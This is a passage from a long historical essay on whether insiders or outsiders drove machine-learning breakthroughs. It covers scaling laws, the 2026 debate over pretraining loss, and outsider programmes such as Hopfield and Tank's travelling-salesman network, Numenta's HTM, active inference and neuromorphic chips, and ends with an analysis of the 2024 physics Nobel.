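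By 2019 Sutton was as much an insider as anyone in AI. His essay has no formula, so a company could not use it to predict how much better a bigger model would be. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were a good example of the essay's lesson, because they rely on text written by people.

The belief in scale came from insiders. A mixed team led by two newcomers took the measurements that made this belief persuasive, and computer scientists at Baidu and elsewhere had already done part of that work.

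### A habit or a theory

周 reports that Kaplan told an interviewer the most useful part of his physics training was the habit of looking for the largest and most important trends and describing them as precisely as possible. The 2020 work fits that description. Kaplan and colleagues ignored differences in depth and width that most ML researchers of the time would have tried to optimise. They treated the exponents as the main result, and said that constants such as 8.8 × 10¹³ have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the tokenization.

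The researchers measured the scaling laws without using any theory from physics. Quantum gravity is irrelevant to language models, and the team did not derive the exponents from the statistical mechanics of the 1990s. In their discussion, they compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. They hoped that someone would later find the equivalent of statistical mechanics to explain their results.

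Kaplan and his student Utkarsh Sharma proposed one explanation later in 2020. In a simplified version of their geometric argument, a network approximates a smooth function of d variables by cutting the space into N cells and fitting a flat piece in each. A cell's side is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error inside it grows with the square of the side, and the squared error with the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would then mean that text varies in about 53 independent ways. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) points out that a similar law already existed in older theoretical work, which Sharma and Kaplan did not know about.

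The team's preference for clean lines also led them to leave out the weights that later turned out to matter for the budget rule.

Computer scientists had also fitted scaling laws, so Kaplan and McCandlish's physics background may have helped mainly by making them willing to trust a trend they could not explain. This is a guess about their temperament, and one successful case cannot confirm it.

Anthropic, which Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and four others founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, has acted on a similar guess. According to 周, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that two-thirds of its first 15 or so employees had doctorates in physics, and the company had an internal "Physicist Pipeline" to train physicists in ML. In 2023 Dario Amodei estimated that 30 to 40 physicists worked there. Other physicists have gone to Google DeepMind, to robotics companies and to Suno, which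 makes software that writes songs. One physicist, Yao Shunyu, left a postdoctoral post after two weeks to join Anthropic. He compares AI today to physics in the eighteenth century, when one person could do both theory and experiment. These examples are all successes, collected for an article about physicists, so they cannot show whether physicists do better in AI than people from other subjects.

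### Pretraining loss in 2026

In 2026 the loss is again central to an argument about how to predict AI's progress. Jakub Pachocki, a computer scientist who is now OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as mostly a way of harnessing one simple process, training a program to predict or, equivalently, compress a very large body of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use the loss to set common safety standards.

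OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed sample of its own code. Code is more predictable than web pages, so these losses are lower than the 2020 figures and not comparable with them. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

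In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), working with a colleague at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a power law, if a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop should get smaller rather than larger.

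Three explanations are in circulation:

- OpenAI may have been catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. This fits the observation in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.
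- The measurement may be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Recent models also train on more code than older ones did.
- Training methods and data may have improved faster. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small experiments. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

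The first explanation is the simplest and fits the timing, though it relies partly on outside guesses about OpenAI's training runs. The third shows a general limit of scaling laws. An exponent gives the slope of a line, but better data and methods shift the whole line, and the 2020 formulas can't predict when that will happen.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure everything models can do, because companies now follow pretraining with long reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points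 a year gained by the best open-weight models.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, joined the discussion on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

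## Paradigms proposed by outsiders that did not take over

Kaplan and McCandlish moved from physics to language models and succeeded. Histories of machine learning include many people like them, partly because few historians write about newcomers whose ideas had little influence. Since the 1980s, outsiders have proposed at least four programmes that attracted money and skilled researchers but never became the field's usual way of working. Two large projects run by AI insiders had much the same outcome.

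### Hopfield and Tank's travelling salesman

In 1985 John Hopfield and David Tank adapted Hopfield's network, which settles into low-energy states, to solve planning problems. A year later, *Computing with Neural Circuits* presented the method as a model of how nerve circuits might compute. Both men worked in a biophysics department at Bell Laboratories and were outsiders to both AI and operations research, which studies planning and scheduling.

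Their best-known example was the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Ten cities allow 181,440 different tours. The network has one unit for each combination of a city and a place in the tour, so the tour B, A, D, C looks like this:

| City | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
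| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A valid tour has exactly one 1 in each row and column. Potvin and Smith, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, explain how an energy function can reward short tours and penalise invalid ones. With Hopfield and Tank's weights, and with every unit fully on or off, the energy is the sum of four terms:

- 500 for each pair of active units in the same row (a city visited twice)
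- 500 for each pair in the same column (two cities visited at once)
- 100 times the square of the difference between the number of active units and a target number
- 500 times the total distance between cities in neighbouring columns

These terms conflict. Suppose there are ten cities in a square with sides of length 1, the target is ten active units, and each leg of the tour is 0.3 long. Leaving out one city adds a penalty of 100 but removes two legs, which lowers the energy by 300, so an invalid tour has lower energy than a valid one. Hopfield and Tank set the target at 15 instead. Leaving out a city then adds a penalty of 1,100. Switching on an eleventh unit reduces the penalty for missing the target by 900 but adds 1,000 plus some distance to the other terms, so a valid tour has only slightly lower energy.

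Smith's *Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization* (1999) reviews attempts to use Hopfield and Tank's method. In their own simulations of a ten-city travelling salesman problem, 16 of 20 runs ended in valid tours, and about half the runs found one of the two shortest. With 30 cities, they could not find settings that reliably gave valid tours, and their best tour was about 40 per cent longer than the best known.

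In *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, Wilson and Pawley (1988) reported that they could not reproduce even Hopfield and Tank's ten-city result. They had started with 64 cities, but found no settings that worked and returned to the original problem and settings. Of their 100 runs, 15 ended in valid tours, 45 froze in invalid ones and 40 had not settled after 1,000 steps. The valid tours were only slightly better than random ones. Wilson and Pawley thought Hopfield and Tank had been "very fortunate" in the few simulations they tried.

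If the method really succeeded 15 per cent of the time, the chance of 16 or more successes in 20 runs would be about one in six billion, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The two teams must have been running different procedures, and Hopfield and Tank had not published how they simulated the network or when they stopped it. Paielli (1988), in *Simulation tests of the optimization method of Hopfield and Tank*, a NASA report, attributes the discrepancy to an error in the original article, which misstated one setting by a factor of about 10,000. Paielli found that with a reasonable value the network performed "generally as claimed".

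The ten-city result was probably better than the famous failure to replicate it suggested, but the method still had trouble with larger problems. In *Traveling Salesman Heuristics and Embedding Dimension in the Hopfield Model*, Kahng found that about 85 per cent of runs on random ten-city problems gave invalid tours with the published settings, while one of his modified versions succeeded on almost 92 per cent. Kahng also complained that researchers had treated the method "with kid gloves" instead of holding it to the same standards as other ways of planning tours. By the mid-1990s, conventional programs routinely found the best tour of 100 cities within minutes on a workstation.

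Smith thinks the early controversy did lasting damage, because later versions that guaranteed valid answers got little credit. The idea survives in Ising machines, devices built to find low-energy states of networks of two-valued units. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) trace this line of work back to Hopfield and Tank in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. *A detailed algorithmic study on a reuse-aware, near memory, all-digital Ising machine* (2026) reports more accurate answers to the travelling-salesman problem than those from a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by mixing and mutating them. Genetic algorithms are not the strongest conventional methods for that problem, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether such machines could replace conventional programs.

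### Hawkins and the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins became known for the Palm handheld computers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*, he returned to an early passion for neuroscience in 2002, founded a research centre, and in 2005 co-founded Numenta, a company that aimed to reverse-engineer the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. He was an outsider to AI by training and employment, and he had his own money and a company to pursue his theory.

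Numenta's method, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Struye and Latré (2020), in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction*, describe its steps:

1. An encoder turns each input into a long row of bits, most of them 0, so that similar inputs share active bits. If each whole number switches on five neighbouring bits starting at its own position, 1 and 3 share three bits, while 1 and 6 share none.
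2. A "spatial pooler" connects these bits to 2,048 columns of model nerve cells and activates the 2 per cent that receive the most input. Connections from active bits to these columns then strengthen and the others weaken, which is a form of Hebb's rule.
3. A "temporal memory" connects cells in different columns. A cell that has often fired just after the currently active cells enters a predictive state. If its column becomes active next, only the predicted cells fire, so the same input produces different activity after different histories.
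4. A single ordinary layer of weights turns the active cells into a prediction.

HTM does not use backpropagation, and it keeps learning while it predicts. Numenta's researchers used it to predict the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead from half-hourly counts, and found that it did about as well as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network.

Struye and Latré, at the University of Antwerp, repeated the comparison with more careful tuning. They found that Numenta's LSTM had lost its memory of earlier data each time it was retrained. In the table, an error of 1 means a model did only as well as a guess that repeats the count from the same time the day before.

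| Predictor | Error | Error without day and time | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTM, Numenta's version | 0.515 | – | 276 |
| HTM without temporal memory | 0.478 | 1.93 | 72 |
| Tuned LSTM, most accurate | 0.324 | 0.364 | 483 |
| Tuned LSTM, fast | 0.331 | – | 50 |

The best LSTM's errors were about a third smaller than the best HTM's. Removing the temporal memory, the part that implemented most of Hawkins's theory of sequences, made HTM faster and more accurate. HTM also relied heavily on the day and time as inputs, and without them it did worse than the naive guess.

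This was one dataset with a simple daily rhythm, and predicting it may not require a memory for sequences. The best LSTM received the last 75 readings at once and did not use its own memory. Struye and Latré also accept that HTM is competent at detecting anomalies, such as unusual readings in a data stream. But Numenta had chosen prediction as the task for the comparison.

In January 2025 Numenta divided its work between two organisations. The company applies what it learned from neuroscience to deep learning, while a nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, pursues Hawkins's newer theory that each small column of the cortex learns its own models of whole objects. The project's first system, Monty, learns by moving a sensor over an object. If it detects a curved rim, moves down nine centimetres and detects a flat base, it keeps only the objects in its memory that have those features at that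 distance. Several modules that each do this can vote on which object it is.

In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty on a standard set of household objects. They found that it recognised the objects by overall shape and could learn new ones quickly without overwriting the old, which is difficult for ordinary deep networks. They call Monty "still in a nascent stage of development". The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a progress review, lists a working prototype linking Monty to MuJoCo, a physics simulator that roboticists use, and progress in modelling objects made of parts. In 2026 Monty is a small research project, and HTM has no significant place in mainstream machine learning.

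### Friston and active inference

Karl Friston trained as a psychiatrist and became one of the world's most cited neuroscientists, largely for his statistical methods for analysing brain scans. From the mid-2000s he developed the free-energy principle, which holds that any living thing that persists must act as if it were keeping the surprise of its observations low. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the creature's internal model gives to o.

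Computing surprise directly is usually too hard, so the theory uses a quantity that can never be smaller than it, the free energy:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

The sum covers all possible hidden states s, and q(s) is the probability the creature currently assigns to each. Suppose a cat is behind a door with probability 0.5, and a scratching sound occurs with probability 0.8 if the cat is there and 0.2 if it is not. The joint probabilities of the sound with each state are then 0.4 and 0.1. If the creature hears the sound and still believes the chances are even, F is about 0.92. If it raises its belief that the cat is there to 0.8, F falls to its minimum of about 0.69, which equals the surprise, −ln 0.5. The rules of probability also give 0.8, so minimizing F leads to the correct belief.

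Active inference extends the free energy principle to action. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, which is low if the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations or to reduce uncertainty. In a standard example, food is in one of two arms of a maze, and a signpost elsewhere shows which one. Reading the signpost yields no food, but it removes ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of uncertainty, so the agent reads it first. Defenders consider this an advantage over Q-learning, which needs a separate rule to make it explore.

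Friston's proposal was closer to machine learning than his career suggests. Hinton and colleagues had used the same free energy in the 1990s, and in 2013 it became the training loss of variational autoencoders, a common kind of image model. Critics have therefore concentrated on what active inference adds. One old objection is that a creature that tries to avoid surprise should stay in a dark, quiet room forever. Friston and his allies answered in 2012 that people's internal models do not predict a life in the dark, so the room would surprise them. This answer works, but it moves the creature's goals into its model, where a designer has to specify them by hand, much like a reward function.

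A second objection came from people who had worked on active inference. In 2021 Beren Millidge and two colleagues showed that extending the free energy to the future in the most natural way gives a quantity that discourages exploration. The term that favors reducing uncertainty comes from a different definition, which needs its own justification. Friston has also said that the free energy principle, like the principle of least action in physics, cannot be falsified. That is a defensible view of a mathematical framework, but it means that only particular systems built on it can fail a test.

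The best results for active inference so far come from Verses AI, where Friston became chief scientist. In 2025 its researchers reported that an agent called AXIOM learned simple video games written by the company within 10,000 steps, and did better than strong deep learning agents given the same experience. They also reported beating trained systems on a simulated household tidying benchmark, which is better evidence because others had built the benchmark. Both results concern learning or planning in small worlds. Nobody has shown that active inference can match deep learning on language or large collections of images. In 2026 it remains a minority programme that is more influential in neuroscience than in AI.

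### Neuromorphic chips

Carver Mead, the Caltech chip designer who admired Hopfield's 1982 paper, began building circuits that imitate nerve cells in the 1980s and called the circuits neuromorphic. An ordinary computer spends much of its energy moving numbers between memory and processor. The brain does not separate the two, and its cells communicate mostly by brief spikes, so a cell that isn't spiking uses little energy.

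A common model of a spiking cell keeps a running total of its input. Suppose the total loses 10 per cent at every step, each incoming spike adds 0.3, and the cell fires when the total reaches 1. With a spike at every step, the total goes 0.3, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03, and the cell fires at the fourth step. With a spike at every second step, it fires at the ninth. With a spike at every fourth step, the total never gets above 0.88, so the cell never fires.

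In 2014 IBM announced TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking cells and 256 million connections that ran on about 70 milliwatts. A graphics card of the kind that trained AlexNet drew more than 200 watts, though it also did far more arithmetic. LeCun objected that nobody had shown that spiking networks could come close to the best accuracy on any task of interest. Such networks had long been hard to train because a spiking cell is a threshold unit, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. In 2016 IBM's team replaced the missing slope with an approximate one, trained networks by backpropagation on ordinary computers, and moved the finished weights to the chip. These networks came close to the accuracy of the best conventional ones on several small image and speech tests, with far less power.

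By then, the chips used a learning method taken from the programme they were meant to replace. In 2023 IBM presented a successor, NorthPole, that kept the memory next to the arithmetic units but dropped the spikes and ran conventional networks. Intel continued with spiking chips and in 2024 built a research machine with more than a billion model neurons. Mead's idea has had more success in sensors. Ulmann and colleagues trace a large body of work on vision sensors to his artificial retinas, and companies now sell cameras that record only changes in brightness.

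Analog circuits, which Mead favoured and TrueNorth did not use, have another limit. Ulmann and colleagues note that greater precision can make them exponentially more expensive, so they suit calculations that tolerate rough numbers, such as those in neural networks. Work on analog circuits therefore continues, but in 2026 companies train and run the leading models on digital chips built for matrix multiplication.

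### Insiders who also fell short

Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984, was firmly an insider in symbolic AI. He had a doctorate in AI from Stanford and had won the field's main prize for young researchers in 1977. Lenat believed that programs failed because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that a person who has died stays dead, and that people would have to enter this knowledge by hand as logical rules. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Three decades later, Cyc held more than 24 million rules and facts, had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and was still unfinished. It had some paying customers, including a hospital that used it to answer researchers' questions about patients. But language models trained on ordinary text now answer most commonsense questions without hand-written rules.

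Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 with government money and the backing of the country's largest computer companies. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from a national computing laboratory. The plan was to build parallel computers that would run logic programs and use them to understand speech, translate and give expert advice. A logic program consists of facts and rules from which the machine draws conclusions. The project's engineers built fast parallel machines for logic, but by the time it wound down in the early 1990s, ordinary commercial computers had improved so much that few people wanted special ones, and the planned applications had not appeared.

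Cyc and the Fifth Generation project failed for reasons much like those of the outsiders. Cyc became more laborious as it grew, as Hopfield and Tank's method did. The Fifth Generation project, like the neuromorphic engineers, relied on special hardware while general-purpose chips were improving every year. An insider's training did not prevent either problem, and Hinton's capsule networks did not take over even though he was an insider.

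### The missing denominator

The comparison between insiders and outsiders needs to include failures, because a count of successes alone doesn't show what fraction of each group's proposals succeeded. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate this.

| | Proposals | Successes | Share of all successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 200 | 5 | 56 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
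| Insiders | 40 | 4 | 44 per cent | 10 per cent |

Outsiders would have produced most of the nine successes, yet a proposal from an insider would be four times as likely to succeed. A historian who studied only the successes would not see this difference in success rates and might conclude that a field should listen to outsiders more. The share of successes shows where past breakthroughs came from, but the success rate is the better guide to the next proposal if nothing else is known about it.

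Nobody knows how many paradigms insiders and outsiders have proposed in machine learning. An insider's failed proposal often survives as a conference paper, but an outsider's may survive only as a rejected manuscript or an unanswered letter. Outsiders have therefore probably made more proposals than insiders, and theirs are harder to count. The four programmes described here are not enough to estimate the total. People remember them because a Nobel laureate, a successful entrepreneur, a celebrated neuroscientist and a famous chip designer were behind them, and most outsiders have no such advantages.

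### Slow success or failure

Backpropagation also looked like a failure for years, and a critic in 1975 or 2000 would have written it off. Defenders of all four programmes can cite this history, but the comparison again leaves out the unpopular ideas that failed and were forgotten. That some neglected ideas succeed is a reason not to dismiss HTM or active inference outright, but it doesn't make either of them likely to succeed.

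How an idea performs while it is out of favour is better evidence. In the 1990s and early 2000s, convolutional networks performed about as well as competing methods on handwritten digits, and they improved with more data and computing power, both of which were getting cheaper. HTM was outperformed on a task chosen by the company developing it, and it improved when Struye and Latré removed a central part. Hopfield and Tank's method got worse as the problems grew. Spiking networks had specially designed hardware, which convolutional networks had lacked, but they still depended on backpropagation for their best results.

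We can't judge a young idea by this test. Werbos's method had only one real application in 1974, and by these standards it would have looked no better than Monty does now. Monty's developers at least claim something that others can check, that it learns new objects quickly without forgetting old ones. If that advantage holds on someone else's benchmark, and grows as the number of objects rises from dozens to thousands, Monty will look more like the convolutional networks of the 1990s than like HTM.

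## What the cases share and why their labels shift

Ten cases are too few for statistics, but they show how much the split between insiders and outsiders depends on how we count. The table answers the five questions for each case. The training and community columns describe the people whose version of the idea spread, so for convolutional networks they describe LeCun, not Fukushima.

| Case | Training | Community at the time | Origin of the core idea | Who made it work and spread it | Reception by the field's leaders |
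|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of AI, 1943–69 | Psychiatry, logic, political science, psychology | None before 1956 | Brain research, logic, the study of organisations | Newell, Simon and Shaw; Rosenblatt for neural networks | Symbolic AI became the orthodoxy and opposed Rosenblatt |
| Hopfield networks, 1982 | Physics | Physics and biology | Statistical physics | Hopfield, then Hinton and Sejnowski | Physicists keen, AI's leaders resistant |
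| Backpropagation, 1986 | Psychology (Rumelhart) | Psychology | Control theory, numerical analysis | Rumelhart's group, then Sejnowski | Doubtful |
| Reinforcement learning, 1977–89 | Computer science, some psychology | Computer science | Animal psychology, control theory | Barto, Sutton, Watkins, Tesauro | Little notice at first |
| Convolutional networks, 1980–89 | Computer science (LeCun) | Neural networks | Physiology of the cat's cortex | Fukushima, then LeCun's group | Vision researchers uninterested |
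| Statistical methods, 1972–95 | Information theory (Jelinek) | Speech engineering | Information theory, statistics | IBM and BBN; Vapnik at Bell Laboratories | Dismissive until DARPA's contests |
| Deep learning revival, 2006–12 | AI and computer science | Neural networks | Earlier neural network research | Hinton's group, with Li's data and Nvidia's chips | Sceptical, then quick to adopt |
| Transformer, 2017 | Mostly computer science | ML at Google | Attention, from ML | Google's team, then OpenAI | Some doubt, quick adoption |
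| Scaling laws, 2020 | Physics (Kaplan, McCandlish) | ML at OpenAI | Learning curves, from ML | OpenAI, corrected by DeepMind | Welcome at OpenAI |
| Programmes that did not take over, from 1985 | Physics, psychiatry, engineering | Other fields or their own companies | Physics, brain research | Small groups of supporters | Early interest, then neglect |

The first and last rows can't be included in a count of insiders and outsiders. AI had no insiders before 1956, and the programmes in the last row are on the list because outsiders proposed them. That leaves eight cases.

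| Case | By training | By community | By origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield networks | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Backpropagation | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Statistical methods | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Reinforcement learning | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Convolutional networks | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Scaling laws | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Deep learning revival | Inside | Inside | Inside |
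| Transformer | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| **Outside, of 8** | **4** | **3** | **5** |

Outsiders account for three of the eight cases when classified by research community, four by training and five by origin of the idea. Three cases change label depending on the measure. Computer scientists built reinforcement learning and convolutional networks on ideas from psychology, control theory and physiology, while two physicists at OpenAI led the work on scaling laws with a method ML researchers already used. Some classifications are judgement calls. For example, Kaplan was still a physics professor in 2020, and counting the scaling team as outsiders for that reason would split the cases evenly by community, four to four.

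### Why the labels are unstable

The field's boundary changes over time, and Rumelhart counts as an outsider in 1986 partly because AI did not yet include his subject. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that neural networks and pattern recognition were then largely outside AI, and that the papers from the first ML workshops read like the work of a different field. Even at a single date, the boundary depends on how it is drawn. *Taking census of physics* (2019) began with about 3.2 million papers in 294 physics journals, then found another 4.5 million in other journals that cite physics papers, and are cited by them, in the same way as papers in physics journals. Including these papers makes physics about 2.4 times as large, so many people who publish outside physics journals count as insiders by citation.

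Success also changes how people remember a career. The physicists Berloff and Laussy complain in *The Ising machine that thinks* that commentators wrongly called Hopfield a computer scientist after he won the Nobel Prize. Anyone who believed the commentators would count him as an insider, which would reduce the number of outsiders by community from three to two. Hinton is often called the godfather of AI, but he describes himself as "really a psychologist" in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg writes in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that colleagues call him the Father of AI. James Bower, a neurobiologist who was present early in the neural network revival, replied in *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks* that such titles are very tricky to assign, because most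 of the algorithms are old and the recent progress came mainly from faster computers and more data.

Most breakthroughs came from several people building on each other's work, so the label of insider or outsider depends on who gets the credit. If reinforcement learning is credited to Klopf, whose theory started the project at Massachusetts, and convolutional networks to Fukushima, the number of outsiders by community rises from three to five. If instead backpropagation is credited to Hinton, who had a post in computer science, and the statistical turn to Pearl, the number falls from three to one.

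Prizes tend to hide these chains. Hinton says in the Nobel interview that he and Sejnowski worked equally on the Boltzmann machine and that neither would have had the theory without the other. In the 1980s they agreed to share the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it. Hinton offered Sejnowski half in 2024, but Sejnowski declined because the award also covered later work, and they used the money to set up a prize in his name. Isabelle Guyon's work was also under-recognized, according to the science writer Ananthaswamy. In *Machine Learning's Arc Of History*, he calls her the brains behind support vector machines, along with Vapnik and Boser, and says that she did not get enough credit in the 1990s.

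Finally, the person credited with an idea is often the last to discover it, because others then learn it from them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) says that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" backpropagation, and cites Werbos and Linnainmaa. Shun-ichi Amari, whose memory networks preceded Hopfield's by a decade, told JST, Japan's science and technology agency, that the laureates had rediscovered Japanese ideas and advanced them. Amari won the Kyoto Prize in 2025 for his work on the theory of AI, and the Kyoto Prize's *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025) lists him as a mathematical engineer.

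Some of the arguments about priority are much angrier. Schmidhuber (2025), in *IAIFI Research Panel*, accuses Hopfield and Hinton of republishing methods from Japan and Ukraine without credit. The accusation is too sweeping, since Hopfield's 1982 paper cites two of Amari's. When Grossberg claimed priority, the physicist Sara Solla, who had written a paper with Hopfield, objected that he was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper and its almost 28,000 citations. Grossberg (2024) posted the exchange. Citations show whose version spread, not who came first. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes this distinction in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, writing that Werbos was bad at marketing his work, but that Voltaire's skill in promoting Newton's discoveries did not make them Voltaire's.

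Crediting the first discoverer would change the labels again. Credit for reinforcement learning's use of temporal differences would go to Samuel, one of machine learning's earliest insiders.

### Whether the 2024 physics prize was for physics

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Hopfield and Hinton the 2024 physics prize for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Within minutes, physicists began arguing about whether the work was physics. In Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*, the astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard says it is "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder says the research belongs to computer science. Hinton was surprised by the award. "I am not a physicist," he told Meyer (2024), in *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics*, and he has said that he gave up physics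 after his first year at university because the mathematics was too hard.

The academy's case rests partly on equations. In Hopfield's network, the weighted sum that reaches a unit has the same form as the Weiss molecular field, which describes how the atoms of a solid affect the magnetism of one atom. The network's energy has the same form as a magnet's. The academy also argued that neural networks had become useful to physicists, for example in the search for the Higgs boson. That is a weaker argument, since physicists use many tools that are not physics.

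The five questions help to separate the disagreements. The academy's account covers three pieces of work from the 1980s, and they get different answers.

| | Hopfield network, 1982 | Boltzmann machine, 1985 | Backpropagation, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Physics | Psychology and AI (Hinton), physics (Sejnowski) | Psychology (Rumelhart), psychology and AI (Hinton) |
| Employer | Caltech, in chemistry and biology | Carnegie Mellon, in computer science (Hinton) | San Diego, in psychology (Rumelhart); Carnegie Mellon (Hinton) |
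| Journal | *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | *Cognitive Science* | *Nature* |
| Origin of the idea | Statistical physics | Statistical physics | Control theory, numerical analysis |

Hopfield's network was physics by its inventor's training and by the origin of its ideas. The Boltzmann machine was physics mainly by origin. Hinton recalls that its inventors were so sure it was how the brain works that they thought it might win the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Backpropagation was not physics by any of the four tests, yet it trains almost all of today's AI. Ananthaswamy similarly told Scientific American that the link with physics became more tenuous with the methods that made layered networks easier to train. So the critics are wrong about Hopfield's network but largely right about the methods that matter most to modern machine learning.

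*NERDS clarify AI's Physics Nobel* (Szell, Ma and Sinatra, 2024), written by three data scientists who trained as physicists, tries to settle the matter with data. They report that a 2015 analysis, which Szell and Sinatra co-wrote, had already placed Hopfield's 1982 paper among millions published outside physics journals whose citation patterns matched those of physics papers. The same group included six other papers that won physics Nobels. The analysis is better evidence than opinion, but it doesn't cover Hinton's work, and it counts the citations a paper receives as well as those it makes. In a comment published by RIKEN (2024), Amari credits Hopfield with attracting many theoretical physicists to the subject. Their citations would make his paper look more like physics than it did when he wrote it.

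Other defenders reject the question. The physicist Matt Strassler told Scientific American that the research belongs to all the fields it joined. Bialek says that disputes over which discipline owns a discovery wrongly assume that disciplines have fixed borders. Physicists once mocked the study of solids as "squalid state physics", and it is now one of their largest subjects. For decades, general relativity was studied mostly in mathematics departments. Hopfield goes further in his Nobel lecture, *Physics is a point of view* (2025), whose title comes from his belief that physics is a way of working, not a set of subjects. By that definition he never left physics, and neither did Kaplan, whose scaling laws came from a physicist's habit of looking for the largest trend. The scaling laws would then count as an idea from outside, bringing the total to six of the eight cases.

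When asked in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* whether he had been a computer scientist or a physicist, Hinton said he was someone "who doesn't really know what field he's in" but wanted to understand the brain.

### Patterns that hold under every definition

Several of the cases combine an idea from outside the field with years of work inside it. Reinforcement learning fits best, since Barto and Sutton, working in a computer science department, spent about a decade turning animal psychology into algorithms. Convolutional networks fit too. Backpropagation fits if Hinton's years in AI count as inside work, and statistical speech recognition fits if fifteen years on the field's own problem do. The exceptions are the deep learning revival and the transformer, which needed no new idea from outside, and the scaling laws, which took two newcomers about two years. Hopfield's network fit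 the pattern only once other people developed it. The pattern also doesn't distinguish successes from failures, since Hawkins worked on the neocortex for more than twenty years and Friston has worked on the free-energy principle for about as long.

Most of the cases involved a delay of ten years or more. Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the *Nature* paper on backpropagation, eleven between Witten's rule and Sutton's paper on temporal differences, and ten between Amari's 1972 model and Hopfield's. IBM's speech group needed sixteen years before its approach clearly won, and the neocognitron came 32 years before AlexNet. The exceptions are the two most recent cases. The transformer came three years after attention, and OpenAI published its scaling laws three years after Baidu's. These delays, like the insider and outsider labels, depend on which work is counted as the start.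 Counting from Schmidhuber's 1991 network, for example, the transformer took 26 years.

A long delay is also not evidence that an idea is promising, as Hawkins's and Friston's programmes show. Hinton likes to compare neural networks to continental drift, which geologists rejected when Alfred Wegener, a climatologist, proposed it. In the same interview, Hinton more cautiously advises young researchers to pursue an unpopular idea until they find out why it is wrong, and adds that it usually is.

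**A young or open field.** All three cases with outsiders by community began before 1990, and all three cases since 2006 have insiders. This is the clearest trend in the table, though with three cases on each side it could be chance. It is more likely to reflect ML growing large and rich enough to hire outsiders than young fields being open. McCandlish went from quantum gravity to OpenAI in 2018 and immediately became an insider by employment, while nobody offered Werbos anything similar in the 1970s. Young fields can also be closed, since AI was barely ten years old when its leaders were trying to keep money away from perceptrons.

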